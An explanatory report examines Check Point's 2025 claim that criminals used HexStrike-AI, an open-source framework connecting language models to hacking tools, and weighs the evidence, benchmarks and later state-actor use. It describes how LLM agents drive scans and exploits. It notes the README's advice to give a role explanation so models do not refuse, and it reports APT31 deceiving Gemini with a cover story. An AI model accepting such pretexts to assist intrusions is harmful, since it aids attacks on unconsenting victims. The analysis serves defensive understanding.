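# Check Point's 2025 report that criminals were adopting the HexStrike-AI attack framework

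## What Check Point reported in September 2025

HexStrike-AI is an open-source framework that lets a large language model (LLM) call many existing security tools. Its developer, Muhammad Osama, offered it to people who test computer systems for weaknesses. At the start of September 2025, the security company Check Point published a blog post by Amit Weigman, "Hexstrike-AI: When LLMs Meet Zero-Day Exploitation". The post reported that criminals had begun discussing the framework and said they had begun using it against flaws that Citrix had disclosed on 26 August. Weigman also warned that tools of this kind would shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its mass exploitation, leaving defenders less time to install a fix.

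The three Citrix flaws were in NetScaler appliances, which sit at the edge of a company's network and handle traffic and remote access. Each flaw has a CVE number, the public identifier for a known software flaw. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. Red teams are security staff who, with the owner's permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses, while threat actors are people or groups who attack systems for money or for a state. Both need exploits, so a tool that Osama built for red teams can be useful to criminals without any changes.

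A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists, while an n-day is a public flaw that has a fix but remains open on unpatched systems. Check Point called all three Citrix flaws zero-days, but it reported attacks on only CVE-2025-7775, which lets an attacker run code on an appliance without logging in. Attackers had already used it to install webshells, small programs that let them return to a hacked server and run commands. Check Point had no confirmed attacks on CVE-2025-7776 or CVE-2025-8424. Citrix had published the flaws and released fixed builds, so anyone who later used HexStrike-AI against them was attacking n-days, although the post's title suggests otherwise.

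An agent is usually a language model set up to pursue a goal by choosing and running tools in several steps. HexStrike-AI connects such models to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for calling outside programs. Check Point used the word "agent" more loosely. In its summary of key findings, it credits the framework with "more than 150 specialized AI agents", but Weigman later describes them as "150+ tools". The figure is a count of tools such as network scanners.

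### The claims about criminals

Check Point's central observation was that in the 12 hours after Citrix's disclosure, threat actors on underground forums discussed using HexStrike-AI to find and exploit vulnerable NetScaler systems. In its key findings, however, Check Point wrote that the attempts began "within hours of its release", meaning the release of the tool rather than Citrix's disclosure. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025), which covered the post on the day it appeared, put the release of version 6.0 about two weeks before the post, and so roughly a week before Citrix's disclosure.

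Check Point also reported two claims that people had used HexStrike-AI. In a Russian-language forum post, someone claimed to have exploited the new Citrix flaws with it. Other threat actors, according to Check Point, had published lists of vulnerable appliances they found by scanning with the tool, and were offering them for sale. Weigman did not write that these sellers had broken into the appliances.

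The figure that made the headlines, "under 10 minutes", appears in the post in two versions. In the key findings, Check Point attributed it to the criminals, who "claim to reduce the exploitation time from days to under 10 minutes". Later, Weigman wrote in his own voice that work which might take a person days or weeks "can now be initiated in under 10 minutes". The first version relies on forum users' claims about how long it takes to finish an exploitation. The second is a much weaker statement because it covers only starting one, and an operator can start a long job in seconds.

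The key findings mention webshells in the same sentence as the attempts to use HexStrike-AI, so a quick reader will assume the tool was used to install the webshells. In the body of the post, Check Point mentioned webshells when describing CVE-2025-7775 and again when advising defenders to hunt for them, but did not connect them to the framework in either place.

Weigman's claims became firmer over the course of the post. Near the beginning he wrote that the tool "has been claimed to be rapidly repurposed" for exploitation, and in the middle that the skill barrier "seems to have collapsed". He then reported the forum discussions, the post claiming success and the appliances offered for sale. By the end Check Point was describing HexStrike-AI as "already being applied against active zero days" and the danger as "an operational reality".

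### What the screenshots are of

Weigman illustrated the post with seven images, three of which bear on criminal use. The first, according to its caption, shows dark web posts discussing HexStrike-AI shortly after its release. The second shows the Russian post claiming success against the Citrix flaws, with an English version below it that Check Point produced with a Google Translate add-on. The third shows NetScaler systems that Check Point, in the caption, calls "seemingly vulnerable" and attributes to HexStrike-AI. The paragraph that this image illustrates describes the systems as vulnerable, without "seemingly".

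The other four images come from the software, whose source code Check Point had read. One shows the MCP toolkit as a whole. Another shows how the framework offers Nmap, a long-established network scanner, to a language model as a function the model can call. The remaining two show the loop that retries failed operations and the function that runs a command the model supplies. These images are evidence of how Osama designed the tool, but not of who has used it.

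### The argument from the "brain"

Forum chatter about new tools is common and would not by itself justify the post's tone. Weigman's alarm drew on an argument that Check Point had published 19 days earlier in *The Brain Behind Next-Generation Cyber Attacks*. That argument began with research at Carnegie Mellon University on whether language models can carry out an attack across several machines from start to finish.

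On their own, the models routinely failed. They strayed from the task, picked the wrong tools or gave the right tools faulty settings. The researchers then placed a layer of software called Incalmo between the model and the network. With Incalmo, the model chooses from a short list of actions, such as scanning a network or moving from one machine to the next, instead of writing raw commands. Incalmo translates each choice into the right low-level operation. It also records how far the attack has got and maps possible next moves. According to Check Point's summary, models got further with Incalmo than without it in every test environment, and some smaller models using it succeeded where larger ones without it had failed.

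Check Point concluded that the design around a model can matter more than the model's power. A central planner, the "brain", decides what to do, and specialised parts work out how to do it. The company argued that criminals had been building this way for years. It pointed to WormGPT and FraudGPT, underground services that wrap an existing language model in a simple interface, so that a customer states a goal in plain words and never sees the prompts, formatting and retries behind the result. Some services, it wrote, go further and chain several agents, such as one for reconnaissance and another for phishing. It did not name these multi-agent services or describe any attack they had carried out.

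In September Check Point called HexStrike-AI "the clearest embodiment of that model to date". HexStrike-AI fits the model because an operator types something as vague as "exploit NetScaler", a language model interprets the intention, and the framework turns it into a sequence of tool runs. Check Point concluded that a "conceptual architecture" had now become a working tool. This does not fit well with the August post, which treated the architecture as already familiar in the underground. The two posts can be reconciled if the novelty lies in access. Osama had put the whole system on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could download it for free, while customers had to find and pay for the earlier criminal services. Weigman's phrase "widely available platform" suggests this reading, though he did not make the argument explicitly.

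From this design Check Point predicted four effects:

- Speed. Exploiting the Citrix flaws takes an understanding of memory operations, of ways around authentication and of the peculiarities of NetScaler. Weigman wrote that such work had needed highly skilled people and weeks of development. A language model with the right tools could now do the reconnaissance, help to write the exploit and help to deliver it.
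- Parallel attacks. Agents can scan thousands of internet addresses at once, so the number of targets no longer depends on the number of people at keyboards.
- Automatic retries. When an attempt fails, the software can vary it and try again until something works. A larger share of attempts then succeeds, which Check Point called a higher "exploitation yield".
- A shorter window before mass exploitation. This follows from the other three. If attackers need less time for each target and can take on many targets together, owners have fewer days in which to patch.

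Weigman predicted that, with HexStrike-AI available, the volume of attacks on CVE-2025-7775 "will only increase in the coming days". His advice to defenders, above all to patch faster and automate the work, follows from the same reasoning.

### Who was speaking

Check Point published the post on its company blog, dated 2 September 2025, under "Executive Insights", the heading it had also used for the "brain" post on 14 August. According to Check Point's index, the blog has a separate heading for research, which the company had used for its analysis of new Windows flaws in the same month.

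SC Media called Weigman a "Cyber Security and AI Expert", while iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* listed him as director of solution engineering. A speaker biography in siberX's *Upcoming Events* also lists him as director of solution engineering, at Cyberint, a Check Point company, where he helps client organisations anticipate and respond to threats. He previously served for many years in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit.

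Some readers will have seen the report credited to Check Point Research, the company's research arm. Check Point's *We See Threats Before They Hit*, a guest post on a trade site, lists that arm and the former Cyberint team as separate groups. The confusion comes from a press release distributed in South Africa, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits*, which reproduces Weigman's text almost word for word under the research arm's name. It adds the heading "We Told You So?" and attributes part of the conclusion to another employee, the consultant Hendrik de Bruin. In its weekly bulletin for 1–7 September, Check Point Research (2025) covered the report in three sentences and linked to the company blog. The bulletin contained no separate investigation.

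Check Point also sells defences against the kind of attack it described. In August, after describing the attackers' "brain", it had called its own product, ThreatCloud AI, the "planner and brain" of a defence and told business leaders to "mirror or surpass" the attackers' architecture. Weigman's post recommends no product by name, but it urges organisations to deploy AI systems that respond "at machine speed", as ThreatCloud AI is meant to. It also urges them to treat monitoring of dark web discussions as a critical part of defence, which is close to Weigman's own work. The observations may still be accurate, since a firm that monitors criminal forums professionally is likely to see such posts before almost anyone else. But the firm also has a reason to present them as a turning point.

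### How others repeated it

Within days, news outlets were repeating the report with different degrees of certainty. The Hacker News (2025) stayed close to Weigman's observations, writing that threat actors were "attempting" to use the tool and that some claimed success. iTnews called the forum posters "alleged threat actors" and noted that the framework had not yet been independently tested. SC Media, by contrast, opened by stating that cybercriminals had used HexStrike-AI to exploit the Citrix flaws. A month later, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), on the blog Schneier on Security, listed the report among its examples of AI hacking, as a case of hackers using the framework to create agents that scan, exploit and persist inside networks.

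The ten-minute figure also changed as it was repeated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* replaced "initiated" with "accomplished". SC Media treated the figure as the time needed to develop an exploit. Even Check Point Research dropped the attribution to criminals and presented the claim as if it were a measured result, writing that the framework was "reducing exploitation time from days to minutes".

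The people behind HexStrike-AI did not contest the account. In a LinkedIn post that SC Media quoted, they said they had built the framework for defenders, red teams and researchers, "not to fuel malicious activity". They recommended faster patching, AI-driven defence and dark web monitoring, much as Weigman had. Osama told iTnews that attackers would use such tools to cut the time between disclosure and exploitation, and that defenders could use the same technology to detect attacks and patch sooner.

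## How HexStrike-AI works and how well it performs

HexStrike-AI is a Python program that lets a language model use security tools installed on the user's computer. It contains no model itself and relies on an outside one, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. The model connects to HexStrike-AI through MCP, a protocol that Anthropic released in November 2024, according to *PentestChain* (2026), a paper on a similar framework. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that MCP puts tools behind a separate server program instead of building them into the application that calls them. Any application that supports the protocol can then use them.

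### One request, step by step

Suppose a company asks its red team to find out which services a test server exposes to the network. A tester opens Claude's desktop application, explains that the company owns the server, and asks for a scan. The application has already received a list of functions from HexStrike-AI, each with a name, a description and settings to fill in. Claude picks the function for Nmap, the network scanner, and enters the server's address. HexStrike-AI then runs Nmap on the tester's machine and returns the output as text when the scan finishes.

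Claude reads that text and decides what to do next. If Nmap found a web server, Claude may call a tool that checks websites for known flaws. If Nmap found nothing, Claude may scan again with other settings, or stop and write a summary. This repeats until Claude considers the request answered or the tester interrupts.

The Nmap function is a wrapper, a piece of code that takes the settings the model chooses, builds the matching Nmap command and runs it. With wrappers, the model does not have to recall the exact syntax of every tool, but a mistake in a wrapper can spoil every call to that tool, however capable the model is.

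The framework also has retry logic, which Check Point described as keeping "operations stable, even under failure conditions". This is a modest function, since a lot of network software repeats calls that time out. Weigman predicted that failed exploits would be retried with variations until one worked, which requires much more than repeating a call, because something has to work out why the attempt failed and what to change. The project lists modules for recovering from errors and adjusting settings, but it is the connected model that reads the output and chooses the next call.

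The "decision engine" analyses a target, selects tools and tunes their settings. Osama calls it AI-powered in the project's introductory document, the README, which the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms has copied. Since the framework has no language model of its own, the engine's suggestions presumably come from ordinary code. They may still help a model that would otherwise choose badly.

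Osama warns in the README that a model may refuse a bare request to test a website, and he advises users to explain their role and their relation to the site first. The README lists no feature for checking whether the explanation is true, so any refusal has to come from the connected model, which has only the user's explanation to judge by.

### How many tools, and how many agents

The 150 "agents" in Check Point's summary are tools, and Osama's README counts them separately from its "12+ autonomous AI agents".

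Even the smaller number overstates how many agents HexStrike-AI has. The twelve that Osama names include ordinary software components, such as a rate-limit detector, a performance monitor and a module called GracefulDegradation, which keeps the program running when part of it fails. In the usual sense of the word, the only agent in the tester's scan was Claude. Osama's announcement of version 7.0 contributes to the confusion between agents and tools by promising "250+ Specialized AI Agents/Tools".

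The tool count is also inflated. The README's list repeats about a dozen tools under several headings, including the password cracker Hashcat. It counts programs that system administrators use every day, such as the big cloud providers' command-line clients. Users must install most of the tools themselves, and HexStrike-AI can run only those it finds on the machine.

### Does the framework or the model turn intent into action?

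Check Point argued that HexStrike-AI turns vague intent into "precise, repeatable tool actions". It cited a function called execute_command as a demonstration, saying that an AI agent supplies "only a command string" and the framework determines how to execute it.

The example shows nearly the opposite. The connected model does the translating by writing a command string that names the program to run and the settings to use, and the framework runs it. The README describes the corresponding service as one that executes arbitrary commands and caches the results, meaning that it stores them for reuse.

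Check Point's claim is better supported by the wrappers and the decision engine, which handle some of the steps between a goal and a command. But the company also wrote that the design "mirrors exactly" the one in its August post, and the two designs match only loosely. Incalmo, the software behind that post, limited models to a short list of actions, whereas HexStrike-AI offers a separate function for each of its many tools and also lets the model write raw commands.

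Osama rejected the description of his work as a wrapper. He told iTnews that MCP is only the communication protocol of a larger platform, which "analyses targets and adapts strategy automatically". He said it correlates flaws found by different tools, generates custom exploits, estimates which attack chains are likely to work and learns from the results. He accepted a comparison with Metasploit, an older and widely used collection of exploits, but called Metasploit static and said HexStrike-AI was "giving life to hacking tools". The README lists modules with matching names, such as VulnerabilityCorrelator and AIExploitGenerator, but names are weak evidence of how well the modules work, so his claim has to be judged by tests.

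### What the tests found

The README lists a vulnerability detection rate of 98.7%, against 85% for manual testing, and reports written 144 times faster than by hand. Osama does not describe the systems he tested, the people he compared the software with or how he calculated the figures, so readers have no reason to rely on them.

In September 2025, iTnews installed version 6.0.0 of HexStrike-AI, connected it to Claude and had it use common security tools to gather information about websites. This showed that the software ran, but the journalists did not report trying to exploit anything.

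A year later, Thibault Debatty of the Belgian lab Cylab tried HexStrike-AI on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools. *Experimenting with AI driven pentesting* (Debatty, 2026) reports that the framework found 73 tools on his machine, although the documentation advertised 127. HexStrike-AI sometimes passed the wrong arguments to a tool, which made some runs fail completely and caused others to scan something "completely out of scope". Some tools timed out, and the client application hung on web applications larger than a toy example. Debatty judged the framework "unreliable for professional use" and called it an academic curiosity.

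This was one informal trial. Debatty used a single client, 5ire, and did not name the model he connected or count successes and failures. He also dated the Citrix episode to August 2026, a year late. The project's January 2026 README, as recorded by Ecosyste.ms, listed an earlier version of 5ire as unsupported, so the client may have caused some of the hanging. The wrong arguments are harder to excuse, because supplying correct ones is a large part of a wrapper's purpose.

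His verdict is also about professionals. A hired tester who scans outside the agreed scope can breach the contract or break the law, while a criminal has no scope to stay within. Failed runs matter less to a criminal with thousands of possible targets than to a tester with one client.

In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured HexStrike-AI more systematically, using 70 web applications with known flaws in an isolated network. The framework first had to identify each flaw and give its CVE number, then exploit it. If it failed the first stage, the researchers told it the right answer so that they could still test whether it could exploit the flaw. They ran both stages with and without a knowledge base of verified exploit templates.

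| Connected model | Exploit templates | Flaws identified (of 70) | Flaws exploited, with the answer supplied where needed (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 38 (54%) | 43 (61%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 61 (87%) | 57 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | No | 33 (47%) | 38 (54%) |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 56 (80%) | 54 (77%) |

Without help, HexStrike-AI identified about half of the flaws, far below the README's 98.7%. The templates made the largest difference. Attackers may have no verified template in the first hours after a disclosure, so the results without templates are closer to the situation Check Point described. Even those results may be too favourable, because the flaws came from public collections and the models' training data may have included exploits for them, which is impossible for a flaw disclosed the day before. Yu and colleagues also noted that the frameworks often miscalculated memory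 positions when they worked without templates. Weigman had listed an understanding of memory operations among the skills needed to exploit the Citrix flaws.

The study gives Osama some support. The researchers connected five open-source frameworks to the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, and tested them on a subset of 50 flaws. HexStrike-AI exploited the most flaws both without templates (66%, against 48% to 58% for the others) and with them (90%, against 62% to 80%). Since the model was the same, the code around it matters. Yu and colleagues attribute the lead to the way HexStrike-AI separates its tools from the model and trims long error messages that could distract it, although they did not test this by switching the separation off.

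Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 lowered HexStrike-AI's exploitation results by only four to seven percentage points. But both were leading models of 2025, so the comparison shows little about how much worse a weak model would do. Users can also connect newer models, so the framework's results can improve without changes to its code. The test sandbox also contained no software that detects and blocks attacks.

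Peng and colleagues published a larger comparison of 13 frameworks in April 2026. They did not test HexStrike-AI, which they mention only once, as a component that helps developers connect security tools to models, but they did test CyberStrikeAI, a tool of the same kind. Across 22 web-hacking challenges, each attempted twice, the highest possible score was 130. The best framework scored 88 and CyberStrikeAI scored 55, while two general-purpose coding agents with simple instructions and basic tools scored 72 and 69.

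When the researchers removed some of CyberStrikeAI's tools, its score barely changed, because the model wrote its own code to replace them. A count of 150 tools is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a framework is, and a criminal with a good coding agent might do almost as well without HexStrike-AI. But CyberStrikeAI's score is not a reliable estimate of HexStrike-AI's, because HexStrike-AI exploited more flaws in every comparison Yu and colleagues made.

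### From version 6.0 to 2026

Osama created the GitHub repository on 10 July 2025, almost seven weeks before Citrix disclosed its flaws. A copy that Ecosyste.ms last synchronised on 14 August already has the version 6.0 README and shows that 76 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the project. Version 6.0 was therefore public at least 12 days before Citrix's disclosure, which makes Check Point's claim of "within hours of its release" still harder to accept.

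By January 2026 the project had 6,161 stars and 1,390 forks, which are copies in other users' accounts. In August 2026 Osama's profile page showed about 10,900 stars and 2,300 forks. These figures measure interest and include people who never ran the software.

Maintenance of HexStrike-AI has fallen behind. Debatty found the list of reported problems full of unhandled entries and wrote that the code was last changed on 20 September 2025. However, Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the repository on 6 November 2025, and beam's *0x4m4/hexstrike-ai*, a less dependable tracking page, showed one from about late April 2026. Both could have been edits to the documentation, in which case Debatty is right about the code.

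Osama told iTnews in September 2025 that he was working on version 7.0, which would have more tools and a system for looking up reference material. Four months later, the heading of the README still said version 6.0. He has since become head of security operations at Lyrie.ai, where he leads development of another automated penetration testing platform.

### The dispute over publishing such tools

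Osama defended the tool's open release to iTnews, arguing that attackers are adopting automation anyway and defenders should have the same speed. If he is right about the attackers, withholding the tool would mainly deprive people who obey the law. A small company that cannot afford regular penetration tests could use it to find its exposed systems before attackers do.

Equal speed doesn't necessarily mean that attackers and defenders benefit equally. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender still has to test a fix, schedule downtime and install it, and HexStrike-AI does none of that. Defenders also have to deal with the tool's mistakes on their own networks, as Debatty's stray scans suggest.

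In one of two withdrawals in late 2026, the Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued the open version of CyberStrikeAI on 26 November, after buying the tool on 30 September, according to ThreatBook's *News Releases*. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had described attackers using CyberStrikeAI against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, from first reconnaissance to control of an entire network. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that users had made more than 1,300 forks by the time ThreatBook removed the code from GitHub, and that independent copies stayed online. ThreatBook warned people not to trust those copies. It also had a commercial interest in the change, since it replaced the free tool with a "Pro" version inside its product RedAgents.

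The developer of ARTEX, another framework that attackers had used, removed it from GitHub on 8 October 2026. Someone published an English translation there the same day. Operators control ARTEX through a web console that they host themselves and that researchers can identify over the internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

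The count has known faults. It counts internet addresses, so a console that moves to another server is counted twice, and many consoles belong to researchers and red teams. It also covers almost six months, while the median console stayed reachable for only eight days. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), written for the internet-scanning company Censys, reported a much smaller count of 1,465 hosts in early November.

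The figures also don't prove that the removal caused the growth. The other 831 consoles appeared before the removal, most of them probably in September and early October, since so few appeared each week in August. ARTEX was therefore already spreading quickly, and it might have spread even faster if the original had stayed up. The removal did not stop the spread, however. Cox (2026) reported in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that several people were still offering the code for download in late November.

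HexStrike-AI had about 2,300 forks in August 2026, more than CyberStrikeAI had when ThreatBook removed it, so Osama could no longer recall it by deleting his repository. The two withdrawals cannot settle whether he should have published it. If he had not, the idea would still have become public. In October 2025, *PentestMCP* (Ezetta and Feng, 2025) described a library of MCP servers for scanning and exploitation, developed by two researchers at Portland State University.

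## How to check the claim that attackers used it

Anyone could download HexStrike-AI by late August 2025, so criminals could have used it against NetScaler appliances. To judge whether they did, a reader can check the dates, ask what kind of evidence Check Point had, look for other explanations of the same facts, and compare the wording of the claims with that evidence.

### The dates

Check Point's phrase "within hours of its release" does not fit the Citrix flaws, because Citrix disclosed them on 26 August, after Osama had created the repository in July and released version 6.0 in mid-August. Ecosyste.ms and SC Media date version 6.0 a few days apart, perhaps because Osama updated the code before announcing it, but both dates are before the disclosure. The tool had also received some publicity by then. *HexStrike AI Automated Cybersecurity* (Berkowitz, 2025) described it on 16 August, citing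 a security news site.

People who discussed the tool within hours of its release therefore could not have been discussing the Citrix flaws, unless they were already secretly exploiting CVE-2025-7775. Weigman's more specific statement, that the discussions took place in the 12 hours after Citrix's disclosure, fits the timeline, and the key findings probably misstate it. The mistake is still misleading because it suggests that a tool that had been public for weeks set off attacks on the day it was released.

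### The kind of evidence

Check Point reported forum discussions, one claim of success and a list of NetScaler appliances for sale. It published no HexStrike-AI logs, exploit code or malware samples, and named no victim. The discussions are good evidence that criminals were interested. The claim of success is much weaker evidence of a break-in, since people on criminal forums have reputations to build and goods to sell. The list shows that somebody had scanned for NetScaler appliances.

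*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public register of 289 reported attacks up to 17 November 2026, provides a standard for checking the claim. Its top grade, "confirmed", requires a statement from the model's provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator, backed by evidence such as the provider's records or recovered prompts. A case that rests on an attacker's own claim gets the lowest grade, "suspected", and the Russian post is such a claim. Having only one source is a lesser problem, because 201 of the 289 cases have just one independent publisher.

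The lack of reports from victims proves little either way, because HexStrike-AI runs on the attacker's computer and launches ordinary tools. A target would see much the same Nmap scan whether a person or a language model had started it. Clear evidence is more likely to come from the attacker's server or from the company whose model the attacker used, and Check Point published nothing from either.

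### The three flaws and their exploitation record

The flaws let an attacker do different things, according to Citrix's security bulletin of 26 August 2025. Severity scores are out of 10.

| Flaw | Severity | What it allows | What the attack depends on | Exploitation reported by Citrix on 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-7775 | 9.2 | Running code on the appliance, or crashing it | An appliance set up for remote access or user login, or in certain other configurations | Yes |
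| CVE-2025-7776 | 8.8 | Erratic behaviour or a crash | A remote-access gateway with a particular remote-desktop profile | None |
| CVE-2025-8424 | 8.7 | Getting past access controls on the management interface | A connection to one of the appliance's management addresses | None |

Check Point's caption for the Russian post refers only to "the latest Citrix CVEs". The Hacker News reported this as a claim to have exploited all three flaws, which would be odd. According to Citrix, CVE-2025-7776 disrupts an appliance but does not let anyone run code on it. *New Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*, written by Condon for the security company VulnCheck, points out that CVE-2025-8424 requires access to a management interface that owners should not expose to the internet. An outsider who wanted control of an appliance would have started with CVE-2025-7775.

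Attackers were exploiting that flaw before Citrix announced it, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-7775*. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed the flaw as exploited on the day Citrix announced it. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-7775*, published the next day, described the attacker as still unknown.

The webshells can therefore be explained without HexStrike-AI. Somebody had a working exploit before the forum discussions that Check Point observed. Attackers had also been installing webshells on NetScaler appliances through older flaws. Condon cites a mid-August warning from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre about webshells on hacked appliances at several organisations. An investigator who found a webshell in September 2025 could not have determined from it alone which flaw the intruder had used, let alone which tool.

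In principle the original attackers could have used HexStrike-AI, which was public throughout August, but neither Citrix nor Check Point reported that they did.

### Was exploit code public that week?

On 27 August, Rapid7 knew of no public exploit code for CVE-2025-7775, and Tenable had found none for any of the three flaws. The earliest listing in the sources here is Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit for Buffer overflow in Citrix Netscaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway* (2025), which recorded a public exploit on 5 September, ten days after the disclosure and three days after Check Point's post. The listing does not show that the code worked, and other code may have circulated privately or in places these companies did not see.

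If there was no public code, whoever wrote the Russian post had two main options. They could have obtained a private exploit, in which case HexStrike-AI would have done little more than run it. Or they could have developed one with a language model's help, perhaps by comparing Citrix's fixed software with the old version to see what had changed. Developing a working exploit this way would have been remarkable, and the most important evidence in Check Point's report.

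It would also have been difficult. Citrix rated the attack complexity of CVE-2025-7775 as high. Rapid7 explained that exploits for memory flaws often fail because the target's memory is not laid out as the attacker expects. According to Condon, state-sponsored or other skilled attackers tend to use such flaws against chosen targets, while ordinary criminals rarely use them on a large scale. Her example was CVE-2025-6543, a NetScaler flaw with an almost identical description, which attackers had still not exploited on a large scale two months after VulnCheck listed it as exploited.

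The automatic retries Weigman describes are less useful to an attacker here than they sound, because a failed attempt on a memory flaw can crash the appliance, and repeated crashes may alert its owner. HexStrike-AI's later test results without exploit templates also suggest that the tool was poorly suited to an attack without public code. The Russian claim could still be true, but a careful reader should want more evidence for it because of these problems.

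The list of appliances for sale is easier to explain. Finding NetScaler systems that run an outdated version requires only a scan, with or without a language model. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet, was publishing counts of vulnerable appliances that same week, and Toulas (2025), in *Hackers use new HexStrike-AI tool to rapidly exploit n-day flaws*, quoted its figure of nearly 8,000 for 2 September. An attack on an outdated version may still fail, because the flaws depend on how the owner has configured the appliance, so the phrase "seemingly vulnerable" in Check Point's caption is accurate. Sellers could have produced the list with HexStrike-AI, as they apparently said, without exploiting anything.

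### The wording, and what the press made of it

The ten-minute figure is given both as the time to start an exploitation and as the time to finish one, but neither version comes with a measurement. To interpret it, a reader would need to know when timing began, whether the operator already had an exploit, how many attempts failed and what counted as success. Without these details, ten minutes could describe anything from a scan of one appliance to a complete break-in.

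Several outlets removed the remaining uncertainty. The Hacker News had said only that attackers were "attempting" to use the tool, but Toulas's 3 September article opened by saying hackers were "increasingly using" it "in real attacks". TechRadar's *AI-powered HexStrike tool is being used to target multiple Citrix security flaws* stated the use as fact in its headline, although its summary mentioned only "chatter". HEAL Security, reposting a story from Cyber Security News, combined three separate parts of Check Point's post into a single event. In that version, operators used the tool to run code on appliances and "dropped web shells in under ten minutes", and the tool came with "custom NetScaler exploit modules", which Osama's README does not list.

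The strongest version of the claim appears in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The monitor collects news stories and uses software to summarise and classify them. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems*, labelled "AI generated", describes "real-world security breaches" and classifies the case as an AI incident, meaning that harm has already happened, rather than a hazard. A notice on the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

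The OECD entry lists nine news stories, but at least four of them, from SC Media, iTnews, Infosecurity Magazine and TechRadar, relied on Check Point's post and added no evidence. Two others have the same headline. In The Register's headline, "Crims boast of using HexStrike AI against Citrix bugs", the claim is the criminals' own, but the software's explanation under it is that use of the tool "has directly led to" the exploitation of critical flaws. The OECD entry is not independent support, because it relies on news coverage of Check Point's forum screenshots.

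### What Google saw

Stronger evidence that attackers had taken up HexStrike-AI came in February 2026 from Google, which could see attackers' requests to its own language model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered the last quarter of 2025 and described activity by APT31, a hacking group that Google considers government-backed and based in China. APT31 used Gemini to automate the analysis of flaws and produce test plans for specific targets in the United States. Google wrote that in one case APT31 was trying out HexStrike-AI's MCP tooling.

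Google described this work as intelligence gathering about technical weaknesses and reported no resulting break-in. It disabled the accounts and other assets involved. More broadly, it assessed that no state-backed group had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

There is some doubt about how much APT31 used HexStrike-AI. The group lied to Gemini about who it was and what it was doing, and the sample Google published mentions HexStrike-AI as part of this cover story. An attacker could name a well-known security tool just to make a request look respectable. Google treats the trial as real, and the group asked Gemini to analyse test results, so it probably ran some tools. But Google's report does not separate what HexStrike-AI did from what Gemini did when asked directly.

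The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is clearer on this point. Google analysed a suspected China-linked actor that deployed HexStrike-AI and Strix, another framework for automated penetration testing, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The actor combined HexStrike-AI with Graphiti, a memory system that stored the agent's findings about the targets' exposed systems, so the agent could choose its next tool based on earlier results. The tools it switched between included subfinder, which finds a company's web addresses, and httpx, which checks what is running at them. The actor used Strix to find flaws and verify that they were real.

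Google's report is good evidence of real use because it describes the tool's role and identifies the type of target, but the use it describes is reconnaissance. Google did not report that the actor got into either organisation, name a flaw it exploited or say how long it needed. Google concluded that such frameworks could scale up "discovery activities" with little human supervision. This supports Check Point's prediction about parallel scanning but does not test its prediction about exploitation.

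Elsewhere in the same edition, Google reported activity closer to what Check Point had feared. APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google did not connect this activity to HexStrike-AI or say how recently the flaws had become public.

### The FortiGate campaign

The third case involves criminals, as Check Point's did, and far more damage. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, described a Russian-speaking actor with limited skills who was probably after money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this person or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. In several organisations, the intruder then took over the system that manages user accounts and copied complete databases of login credentials.

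AWS did not mention HexStrike-AI. The connection comes from a separate investigation of an exposed server in Switzerland. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, lists that investigation as *LLMs in the Kill Chain*, on the blog Cyber and Ramen. The server held 1,402 files, including stolen firewall settings and attack plans written by language models. According to CyberInsider, the files appeared to come from the campaign AWS had described. This is plausible because AWS had also found the attacker's plans and victims' data on publicly accessible servers.

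Williams (2026) reports in *AI Autopsy* that the operator was using HexStrike-AI in December 2025 and within eight weeks had moved to ARXON, a custom MCP server. ARXON passed data about victims' networks to commercial language models, which proposed the next steps. A second custom program, CHECKER2, handled scanning and connections in parallel. CyberInsider reports that CHECKER2's logs covered 2,516 targets in 106 countries.

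Eight weeks from some point in December ends between late January and late February, so the operator may have changed tools before or during the campaign. Williams does not report what HexStrike-AI did while the operator was using it, or why the operator dropped it. It may have been too unreliable, or too general for repeating the same steps on thousands of firewalls. It may also have given the operator the idea for ARXON, an influence that a search for HexStrike-AI in attack logs would miss.

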